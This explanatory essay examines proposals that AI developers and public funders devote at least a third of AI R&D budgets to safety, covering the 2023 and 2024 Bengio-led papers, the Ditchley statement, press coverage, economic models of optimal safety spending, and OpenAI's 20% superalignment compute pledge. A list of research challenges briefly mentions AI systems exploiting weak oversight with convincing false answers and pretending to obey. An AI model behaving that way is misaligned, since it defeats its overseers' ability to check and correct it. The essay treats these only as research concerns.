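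Weiss-Blatt returned to the subject in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), a review of a documentary whose producers chose AI as their next project after watching Harris and Raskin's talk. The review doesn't discuss the ratios either, but it criticizes the claim that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI, on the grounds that laws on consumer protection, discrimination and much else already apply to AI. A headcount of specialist safety organizations similarly leaves out people who do relevant work elsewhere.

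Narayanan and Kapoor would add many such people to the count. They see AI as a technology like electricity, which people can keep under control without a technical breakthrough. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so they expect email filters, secure browsers and trained staff to provide most of the protection. They expect the same kinds of defenses to help against misaligned AI. None of the headcounts of safety researchers include the engineers who build these defenses. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, *S* is far larger than 300, and one more alignment researcher is worth correspondingly less.

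They also doubt that competition has to end badly. They note that among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong safety record and did well, while Cruise took more risks, lost its license and fell behind. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the riskiest parts of the economy, which would give regulators time to act. Under the race model, by contrast, the danger arrives as soon as someone builds the system.

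The AI Futures Project expects much faster change. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people could control it without aligning it. The timing matters most for AI that could do harm inside the company that built it, before any customer used it. Email filters and license rules would be little help against such harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor want more funding for research on AI risks, especially on questions such as how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, about which they say little is known. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls on governments to "invest heavily in improving resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. That money would count as safety spending in Harris's 2025 ratio but not in his 2026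 one.

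## What did Bengio, Hinton and their coauthors ask for in 2023?

On 24 October 2023, Bengio and colleagues called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, an amount they described as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". The call is one sentence in a paper only a few pages long, published eight days before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.

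The 24 authors included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, as well as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. On a forum that carried their text, one coauthor described it as the first time that experts had jointly told governments and tech companies what to do, "aside from pausing AI". The same coauthor wrote that industry had not taken part, which can only mean that no company took part as a company, because some authors had ties to companies. Pieter Abbeel had co-founded a robotics firm, Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI until that year. Most of the others worked at universities, which stood to gain if public funders spent more on safety research.

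### A share of which budget?

Bengio and colleagues did not define "major tech companies". The term clearly covers Google and Microsoft, but it may not cover Anthropic, which trained frontier models but was still a startup in 2023. Public funders are government bodies that pay for research, such as national research councils.

Canada is one example of how the call might apply to public money. BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* pointed out that some of the authors, including Bengio, were also responsible for carrying out the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The strategy's second phase had a budget of $443 million, a third of which is about $148 million. But the money was for commercialization, technical standards and attracting talent, so much of it might not count as R&D, and the third would then apply to a smaller sum.

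A company's AI R&D budget is only part of its AI spending. It excludes, for example, marketing and the cost of answering customers' questions. Bengio and colleagues did not explain how to treat chips. If a company counts the chips it uses for experiments as a research cost, a third of the budget could pay for a lot of computing power for safety. If it counts them as capital expenditure instead, it could meet the one-third request by spending on salaries and little else.

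The one-third call has no deadline and no provision for an audit. Bengio and colleagues were stricter when they asked companies, in the same paper, to promise specific safety measures if their systems developed specific dangerous capabilities. Those promises were to be "detailed and independently scrutinized". They also wanted regulators to require companies to register models and report incidents. The one-third call is not among the proposed regulations, so a company could ignore it and still comply with all of them.

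The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a press release for the version published in *Science* in May 2024, quotes coauthor Stuart Russell as saying that the paper calls for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct". That fits the proposals on licensing and legal liability, but not the call for companies to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, which would be voluntary.

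### How can 2:1 be "comparable"?

If the whole budget went to capabilities and safety, giving safety a third would leave twice as much for capabilities. Two sums that differ by a factor of two can still be comparable, in the sense of roughly the same size, especially next to the ratios of 30:1 and 300:1 that people were quoting that year. Because the call was for "at least" a third, a company that split its budget evenly would also satisfy it.

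The sentence makes even better sense if the budget also pays for work that is neither safety nor capabilities research, such as turning existing models into a translation app or a tool for radiologists. If a third of the budget goes to work like that and a third to safety, capabilities gets the remaining third and the ratio is 1:1. Bengio and colleagues did not say which split they had in mind.

"Comparable" is hardest to defend if "funding for AI capabilities" includes money outside the R&D budget. Suppose a company spends $1 billion of its $3 billion R&D budget on safety and the other $2 billion on capabilities. It also spends $10 billion on data centers for training larger models. The company has met the call for one-third, but its ratio of capabilities to safety spending is 12:1. "Comparable" is therefore accurate only if "funding" means research funding.

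A company could raise safety to a third of its AI R&D budget by moving money from capabilities or by adding new money. For example, a company with a $1 billion budget might spend $960 million on capabilities and $40 million on safety. Moving $293 million to safety would meet the request and cut capabilities spending by 31%. The company could instead keep capabilities spending the same and raise safety spending to $480 million, which would increase the total budget by 44%.

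The call allows both, and they would have very different effects on the pace of AI development. Some signs suggest that the authors wanted companies to move money. In an undated copy of the paper with a different abstract, Bengio and colleagues call for "shifting AI development and funding towards safety and ethical practices". Frank Hutter, another coauthor, said in the Oxford press release that the right regulation would encourage companies to "shift resources" from making the most capable systems more powerful to making them safer. He also said that the world needed more AI research, not less.

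### Which research would count?

In October 2023, Bengio and colleagues listed five areas that needed breakthroughs:

- **Oversight and honesty:** More capable systems are better at exploiting weaknesses in how people supervise and test them, for example by giving answers that are convincing but false.
- **Robustness:** AI systems behave unpredictably in new situations.
- **Interpretability:** Developers can test large models only by trial and error, because they don't understand their inner workings.
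- **Risk evaluations:** Developers sometimes discover what a model can do only during training, or long after its release, and need to find dangerous abilities earlier.
- **Emerging challenges:** Future systems may fail in ways that researchers have seen only in theory, such as pretending to obey.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that some of these problems were unlikely to go away just because models became more capable. Ren and colleagues later wanted all safety research to meet a similar condition. Bengio and colleagues did not require this, and they introduced the five areas as examples, so a company could argue that other work should count too.

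A company could reasonably count its work on bias toward the third, even though bias isn't one of the five. The one-third call covers "ethical use", and elsewhere in the paper the authors describe algorithmic discrimination as a harm that is already evident. They also reject a choice between present and future harms, arguing that the two often have similar causes and solutions.

The 2024 *Science* version has a longer list of research areas, in two groups. The first keeps oversight, robustness, interpretability and emerging challenges, and adds "inclusive AI development", which means reducing bias and taking account of the values of the many populations that AI will affect. The second covers research to help governments regulate AI or to limit the damage when other safeguards fail. It consists of tests for dangerous capabilities, tests of whether a model is aligned, methods for assessing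 risk, and resilience, meaning tools to detect and defend against threats such as cyberattacks that use AI.

The call includes resilience, so it covers some of the work that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most important. Developing a better filter for fraudulent email might therefore count toward the one-third share.

Much of this work was already going on in 2023. The largest cluster in Toner and Acharya's map of safety papers, for example, is about adversarial examples, a standard topic in robustness research. Companies also had staff who tested models before release or looked for bias.

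The call's definition of safety covers more than alignment, so you can't tell how far a company is from a third by counting its alignment researchers. Suppose a company spends 2% of its AI R&D budget on alignment, 7% on robustness, 4% on evaluations and 3% on bias and misuse. Someone who counts only alignment would say that it needs another 31 percentage points, about a 17-fold increase. Under the call's definition, the company already spends 16% on safety and needs another 17 points, which would about double its safety budget.

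The call also leaves open whether training a model on human feedback counts as safety research. If it does, a company with a large team doing that work could come close to the requested third without hiring anyone.

### What changed in the *Science* version

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* came out on 20 May 2024, the day before the second AI safety summit opened in Seoul. It had 25 authors, one more than the 2023 paper, and they still included Kahneman, who had died that spring.

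In 2023 the authors wrote that humanity was putting "vast resources" into making AI more powerful and "far less" into safety, but they gave no number. In the *Science* version they added an estimate, taken from Georgetown University's counts of research papers, that 1% to 3% of AI publications are on safety. That estimate is the only figure in either version for how effort is currently divided between capabilities and safety.

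That figure is a share of papers, while the one-third call concerns a share of budgets, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that safety funding has to grow between 11-fold and 33-fold. A safety paper that needs thousands of chips costs far more than a theoretical one, and companies keep much of their capabilities research secret. The estimate supports the claim that safety gets little attention, but it doesn't show how much money companies or public funders would have to shift to safety.

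In the later version, the authors also asked for the money to go to the research challenges on their list as well as to safety and ethical use in general, which makes it a little harder to count unrelated work. They suggested that governments could supplement ordinary research grants with prizes or advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product before anyone has developed it.

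The one-third call also gained a citation, to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt. The authors had already cited it in three places in 2023, each time as a source on research problems, not on budgets. One was the sentence after the one-third call, which says that work on "these problems" must become central to the field. The other two were about safety problems that larger models won't solve and the unpredictable behavior of AI systems in new situations.

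The cited paper is a research agenda that sets out open problems in robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems in which people use AI. It is a reasonable source for what the money should pay for. It doesn't work out what share of a budget those problems need, so it doesn't support choosing a third over a quarter or a half, though readers who see it cited in the *Science* call might easily assume it does.

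The one-third call was less prominent in the publicity for this version. The Oxford press release mentions the fraction only in quotations from Hadfield near the end, not in its list of recommendations to governments. The list does include much better funding for oversight bodies, and it compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, a summary for journalists, reports a call for big tech companies and public funders to "invest more" in assessing and reducing risk.

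### Why a third?

Bengio and colleagues did not explain how they arrived at the fraction in either version. They introduced it with the words "Given the stakes". High stakes are a good reason to spend a lot on safety, but they would equally justify 20% or 50%.

The 2023 paper came with a policy supplement, which would have been a natural place to explain how the authors arrived at a third. BetaKit reported that the supplement called for oversight of frontier models, whistleblower protections, licensing, a registry of AI systems, and powers for regulators to audit AI development and pause it if necessary. BetaKit didn't mention an explanation for the figure, but its report was short, so the supplement may still contain one.

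The authors didn't provide one in interviews either. Bengio told TIME that the paper was meant to help policymakers, the media and the public understand the risks and some ways to deal with them. Russell told the magazine that governments had accepted the risks were real and were asking AI researchers, "What is to be done?" Both answers explain why the authors made recommendations at all. TIME also noted that the recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May, but it didn't connect the fraction with that survey.

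The coauthors who spoke about the *Science* version gave reasons for spending much more on safety. Hadfield said that AI labs spent far less on safety than on capabilities and that a third "should be the minimum". Jan Brauner, quoted by the University of Oxford (2024), complained that the AI world treated safety and ethics "as an afterthought". Dawn Song came closest to explaining why the two budgets should be similar. She wanted dedicated resources so that safety work could "keep up with the pace" of capabilities work. That would support equal budgets if a dollar bought as much progress in safety as in capabilities, but nobody has shown that it does.

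The word "comparable" is easier to trace than the one-third figure. On 5 May 2023, days after news broke that he was leaving Google, Hinton wrote on Twitter that people should go on developing AI because of its possible benefits, "but also put comparable resources into making sure it's safe". *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) quotes the tweet. Hinton used the same phrase at the Collision conference in June, soon after comparing 99 people with one. The word appeared again in October in the one-third call, which he cosigned.

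The day after the paper came out, Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety* that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio "as high as one to one", but named no source. For Hinton, the report may be based only on his remarks about "comparable resources", which a journalist could reasonably read as a call for equal spending. Searches found no earlier statement by Bengio that matches the report.

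If the report is right, the one-third call was weaker than what its two most famous authors wanted. That would be unsurprising in a paper that 24 people had to agree on. The wording could reflect a compromise, with "comparable" left over from a demand for equal budgets and "at least one-third" as the lowest share the group would accept. This is a guess, since no author has described the negotiations in public.

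Asking for a budget share also suited the group because its members disagreed about stopping AI development. Bengio and Russell had signed the March 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Hinton had told Reuters in May that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". Abbeel had signed none of that year's earlier open letters and told TIME that he preferred this paper's cautious optimism. All four could support spending more on safety while development continued.

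### The Ditchley statement

A week later, a second group of scientists also asked for one third. In October 2023, Bengio, Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, brought researchers from China and the West together at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. One aim was to inform talks between governments, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

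The participants' joint statement urges the leading AI developers to commit at least a third of their AI R&D spending to safety. It asks government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text in English and Chinese. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Berkeley research group that Russell heads.)

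| | October 2023 paper | Ditchley statement | *Science* version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 October 2023 | 31 October 2023 | 20 May 2024 |
| Companies | Major tech companies | Leading AI developers | Major tech companies |
| Public money | Public funders | Government agencies | Public funders |
| Share | At least a third of the AI R&D budget | At least a third of AI R&D | At least a third of the AI R&D budget |
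| Purpose | Safety and ethical use | Safety, plus governance research for government agencies | The listed research challenges, safety and ethical use |
| "Comparable" to capabilities funding | Yes | No | Yes |

The demands are nearly the same, but the Ditchley statement is narrower. It addresses "leading AI developers", a smaller group than "major tech companies", and it omits "ethical use", which gives a company less basis for counting its work on bias toward the third. The Chinese text is more specific than the English. It asks developers to commit at least a third of their R&D *funds* to AI safety *research*, which leaves less room to count routine work such as content moderation.

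Bengio and colleagues published first, but either group may have agreed on the fraction first. CHAI's announcement is dated 31 October, as is the archived copy of the statement from IDAIS (2023), the organization that grew out of the meeting. CHAI wrote that the meeting took place "earlier this month", so the participants may well have met before the paper came out on the 24th. Bengio and colleagues were also working on their paper before October. Its reference list includes web pages they consulted on 15 September and one they checked on 16 October, but nobody outside the group knows when they added the sentence about a third.

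The two statements aren't independent, because Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang, Song and Hadfield put their names to both. These six made up a quarter of the paper's authors and almost a third of the 19 people who signed at Ditchley. Hinton didn't sign the Ditchley statement. The other 13 signatories, including the physicist Max Tegmark and the former White House adviser Ed Felten, added their support for the one-third figure. The only reason the Ditchley statement gives for that figure is the "immense research progress" that safe AI would need.

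### How the press reported it

The approaching summit helped the paper get attention. VentureBeat called the proposals significant because they came just before the meeting at Bletchley Park, where politicians and technology companies would discuss how to regulate AI. Most news outlets that covered the paper mentioned the one-third call, and many shortened it in ways that changed its meaning.

VentureBeat's headline changed the request from a third of tech companies' AI R&D budget to a third of their "AI budget", though the article itself gave the correct version. If a company spends $10 billion a year on AI, including $2 billion on R&D, a third of its AI R&D budget is about $670 million. A third of its AI budget is about $3.3 billion, which is more than it spends on all its AI R&D. Hemmadi's briefing also dropped the word "AI", referring to a third of companies' "budgets".

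BetaKit wrote that the authors wanted "industry labs" to devote a third of their R&D resources to safe and ethical use. This description omits public funders, whose budgets elected governments could change without any company's consent. It also omits the word "AI", so the authors might seem to want phone or car makers to devote a third of all their research to this purpose.

Insurance Journal described the call as addressed to "companies and governments" but otherwise kept close to the original. TIME named both groups correctly, but it listed the one-third share among policy recommendations, as something for governments to ensure, whereas Bengio and colleagues had appealed to the companies directly. Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage* was unusual in keeping every part of the request, including the comparison with capabilities funding.

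The objections these outlets reported were to the paper's view of the risks or its proposals for regulation, not to its call for a one-third share for safety. VentureBeat cited Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, as arguing that AI's current risks didn't need such urgent measures. He would presumably have rejected a large safety budget for the same reason, but the article doesn't report his view of the fraction.

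Some developers and commentators had warned that licensing would favor large companies, which can more easily handle the paperwork. Bengio told TIME this was a "completely false argument", because only companies building the largest and most capable models would need a license. He was more worried that companies would persuade lawmakers to weaken the rules. Russell said the idea that large AI companies wanted regulation to shut out smaller ones was "utter nonsense on stilts".

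Companies had also complained that regulation in general would bring high compliance costs and too much legal liability. Russell called the claim that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous" and said that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies did. Techdirt later criticized that comparison.

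## Is there a basis for a third, or for any other share?

Bengio and colleagues asked for a third of AI R&D budgets to go to safety but gave no derivation for that figure. Finke, who thinks the safety share "should be very high", chose in *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* to measure what companies publish before arguing for a target. Deriving a share would take four estimates: how likely a disaster is without more safety work, how far spending can reduce that risk, how fast the returns fall as spending rises, and what people lose if the work delays useful AI.

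There are at least surveys for the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers about existential risk, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The other three are mostly guesswork. Economists have put numbers on them anyway, and their answers range from zero to more than a quarter of national income.

### Jones's calculation

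Stanford economist Charles Jones uses standard cost-benefit analysis in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response, mostly by staying at home. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones reasons that if the danger is 10 to 20 years away, spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate.

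The model makes this more precise. A typical person has an income, spends part of it on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest. After a period of *T* years, AI either kills everyone or never does, and the probability of extinction falls as spending rises. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in chances of survival. Jones rearranges that condition into

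*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, *δ* is the risk that remains, and *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness term, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries deliberately low values: 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ*, and 180 for *v*, which is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000. They give a share of about 1.8% of GDP.

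To refine this rough figure, Jones has to specify how spending affects the risk. In the model, some of the risk is unavoidable, and each extra dollar removes a fixed fraction of the remaining avoidable risk, so returns fall steadily from the first dollar.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Part of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
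| Part of that removed by spending one full year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline inputs, the best share to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is half as large, the share falls to 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share is 5.9%. These calculations exclude people not yet born. Counting just one future generation, the size of today's population, raises the share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

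Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," Jones said in an interview with Gilson (2026), adding that it was far above current spending.

### A problem with the baseline

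The 15.8% result is inconsistent with its inputs. Spending that share of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at Jones's value of $10 million a life, so the program costs about four times what it is worth.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period. The equation therefore counts the protection ten years of spending would buy, but only one year of the cost.

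Counting the full cost reduces the best baseline share to zero and the rough figure from 1.8% to 0.18%. The best share would also be zero in most of the simulations. However, with the other inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, the best share is about 8.3% of GDP. Jones's case for heavy spending therefore still holds for readers who accept the surveyed researchers' estimates, but not for those who put the risk at 1%.

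Either way, the answer depends heavily on how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones assumes it would remove half of the avoidable risk, but offers no evidence from safety research for this. It is hard to see what evidence there could be, since nobody has spent anything close to a year's GDP on the problem.

In slides from August 2025, Jones repeated the baseline model and the simulations but ended with a much smaller figure, saying it was straightforward to justify spending "1/3 of 1% of GDP", or about $100 billion a year. The slides include no calculation for this figure, and its resemblance to the one-third call is a coincidence. In the abstract of the book chapter version, Jones kept the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

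### From national income to research budgets

Jones's results are shares of national income, so they can't directly support a particular share of a research budget. Converting them requires a figure for AI R&D spending, which companies don't report in a standard way.

A rough estimate for the two best-documented developers is about $46 billion in 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power this year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If half of that goes to R&D, the share Gan cites for 2025, OpenAI would spend $25 billion on it. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra. A fourth quarter like the third would bring the year to $28.7 billion. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that paying customers used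 at most 27% in the first half of the year. At that rate, about $21 billion is left for research, internal use and free users.

For the whole US industry, $150 billion is a generous round figure, and it is also the high estimate for training in the earlier calculation of spending ratios. The table assumes other AI research stays at that level and safety spending is additional. It uses Jones's published results, without the correction for units.

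| Annual safety spending | Share of US GDP | Safety share of AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| $75 billion, enough to meet the one-third call | 0.24% | 33% |
| $100 billion, from Jones's slides | 0.33% | 40% |
| $310 billion | 1% | 67% |
| $2.5 trillion, the average of the simulations | 8.1% | 94% |
| $4.9 trillion, the baseline | 15.8% | 97% |

The $100 billion figure comes closest to a third, but it has the least support. Combined with the $46 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic alone, it would make safety 68% of the total. The simulations don't support a moderate share either. The best amount is zero in 33.1% of them and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Only 1.8% fall in between, where any budget resembling a third of AI R&D would lie.

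Jones's spending covers anything that reduces the risk, not just research, so it doesn't follow that safety should get 94% of AI research. The slides suggest slowing down or concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. Research alone couldn't absorb such sums quickly. Dividing $310 billion among the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted in 2025 would give each of them $282 million a year.

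Campaigners have already used the result to claim that AI safety is neglected. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) argues in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that funding is more than three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold, too low. The post converts 1% to 8% of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, although 8% would be $2.3 trillion if 1% is $290 billion. At the lower end, a thousandfold gap requires current spending below $290 million. The estimated $220 million for McAleese's 1,100 people is below that threshold, but adding safety staff at the big companies raises the total to $593 million and reduces the gap to about 490-fold.

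The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) reached a similarly large number by a different route in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They asked how much a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. Even with Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates, the planner would pay at least 10% of all consumption every year, forever. But in their comparison the payment removes the risk completely, so it is the most that safety could be worth, and the right amount to spend on research that might fail would be lower.

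One formula gives a figure close to a third. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a 2002 result on computer security by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb to AI agents. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects without protection, and the best amount is often far lower. Because this is a percentage of expected losses, the limit does not depend on what AI companies spend on R&D. For a 1% risk of death at $10 million a life, the expected loss is $100,000 per person and the limit is about $37,000.

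### The cost of delay

In Jones's model, people spend money to make AI safer, and this spending doesn't delay AI. But a company that moves researchers or chips out of capabilities research may delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, and some of the useful ones could save lives.

An earlier thought experiment in Jones's slides shows how much the acceptable risk from AI can depend on whether AI also lowers other death rates. In it, AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who gain little from extra consumption, because they already live comfortably, should accept a risk of 2% at most. If the same AI also halved death rates from ordinary causes, they should accept about 25%, because each person would then be weighing death from AI against death from causes such as cancer, and only the total risk matters.

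In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes this argument further. Considering only the interests of people alive now, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many combinations of assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it fully. A constant safety share would suit that plan poorly, since most of the extra safety work would come during the pause. Giving weight to future generations changes the result, because they would lose everything in a catastrophe but little from a delay of a few years.

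### Models that divide a developer's resources

The closest thing to a derived research share comes from Gan's model of how a developer divides its compute. In the model, a regulator wants to minimize the probability that people lose control of AI during an 18-month period of very fast progress. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later date. In the main results, the regulator may cost customers up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received in that period.

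With that limit, and with safety compute taken from customers at a constant rate, the safety share rises from 5% to 14.8% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. A schedule that changes over time lowers the probability to 51%. This schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety and drops to the 5% minimum by the halfway point in capability. Starting high helps because knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and taking compute from customers early sacrifices little value while the models are still weak.

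The 14.8% comes from the limit on customers' losses. It would be the same if the probability of catastrophe were 25% instead of 75%, because the regulator imposes the largest permitted loss in either case. Under Gan's formula, a constant safety share of one third would require customers to lose about 39% of the value of their services, if they supplied all the extra compute. Setting the limit at that level would produce a share of one third, so choosing the limit amounts to choosing the safety share.

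The returns to safety compute are also an assumption. In Gan's baseline, half of the learning at the initial 5% share needs no dedicated compute, because developers learn from studying the models they already run. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If safety research needed large experiments, the same increase would speed up learning more.

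Other models explain why companies would choose too low a share for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while the harm from a disaster falls on everyone. With more firms in the race, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival could cause the same disaster anyway. Giving each firm more resources makes the race more dangerous when there are many firms but safer when there are few. The model shows how a company's share depends on its competitors, but it doesn't identify a percentage that all companies should adopt.

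*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) had earlier argued that the outcome depends on how much performance a developer loses by being safe. If the loss is small, evenly matched developers all stay careful. The paper considered a large loss more likely, and in that case subsidies that help weaker developers catch up lead everyone to cut corners.

Research on races has since turned to the speed of development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan's companion paper, describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms choose how fast to approach a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms can race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high enough. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because neither firm can see how far the other has got.

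These models give governments a reason to set a minimum, but a badly chosen one could be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose system and others that adapt it for particular uses. In that model, setting the legal minimum for their investment in safety too low can backfire.

### What AI researchers want

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, run by AI Impacts, 70% of 1,329 respondents said society should prioritize AI safety research more or much more than it currently does. The question's original definition of safety research covered work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks instead of improving its capabilities, and its examples included policy research on how to maximize AI's public benefits. Some respondents saw a different version of the question, but their answers did not differ significantly.

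Many researchers in earlier surveys also wanted safety prioritized more. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine-learning researchers "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?" and offered five answers from "much less" to "much more". Of those surveyed, 68% wanted more. The figure was 47% in a similar survey from 2016, though changes in the definition of safety may explain part of the rise.

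None of this supports a particular fraction. A researcher who thinks safety gets 2% of resources and should get 3% would answer "more", and so would one who wants half. Respondents may also have had very different ideas of the current share. "Prioritize" doesn't have to mean money either, since society can also prioritize a problem by passing laws or persuading talented people to work on it.

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research by importance and by how likely further work was to make progress. Ratings like these could help a funder decide which projects to pay for first. Turning them into a total budget would also require estimates of how much risk each project removes per dollar.

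### A third as a focal point

A round number can be useful in a negotiation even if nobody has shown that it is the best one. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people who can't communicate can often coordinate by choosing whatever option stands out, which is called a focal point. When asked where they would meet a stranger in New York, many chose Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to think of it too. "At least a third" could be a focal point for companies and governments that agree safety needs more money but disagree about how much.

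Bengio and colleagues did not make this defense in either version of their paper. The defense would suit a text that 24 people had to sign, and it also fits the race models. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to investing more in safety, its rivals should slow down too. A simple fraction is easier to commit to, and for rivals to remember, than the output of a model with a dozen uncertain inputs. If safety now gets a few percent, it hardly matters whether the target is 30% or 36%.

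But a focal point has to stand out, and a third is only one of several shares people might settle on. Hinton's "comparable resources" suggests a half, and ptd asked for a quarter. A company that wanted to spend less could propose a tenth, which is just as round. Even the precedent for a fixed share is much lower than a third. The US Human Genome Project set aside 3% to 5% of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions.

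People meeting at Grand Central can tell when they have arrived, but companies that agreed on a third could all announce that they had reached it while counting different work and different budgets. They would have to agree on what to measure before the target could help them coordinate.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to use "some percent" of their compute for safety research and some for outside customers, with the rest available for capabilities. Leaving the percentage unspecified avoids having to defend a figure that nobody can derive. A regulator would still have to choose one, and a round number would be an obvious starting point.

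## Did companies or governments adopt a safety share?

In July 2023, three months before the one-third call, OpenAI promised a fixed share of its computing power to safety research. It set up a team to use that share, but people familiar with the team's work later said the company never provided it. Searches found no government that has set a minimum safety share by law. Campaigners and researchers have proposed several minimums, and the newer proposals are mostly based on computing power instead of money.

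### OpenAI's 20%

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the promise in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They were starting a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, within four years, and the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period. They hoped to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. Aschenbrenner, who had counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team that March, had joined the new team by then.

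AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported Leike's tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount". But the 20% applied only to compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by 5 July 2023, so later purchases didn't count. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power that day, reserved 20 of them for the full four years and doubled its total every year, those 20 units would be 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 1.25% after four. If the total doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, they would be less than 0.1% after four years.

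It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one person familiar with the team's work said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the last.

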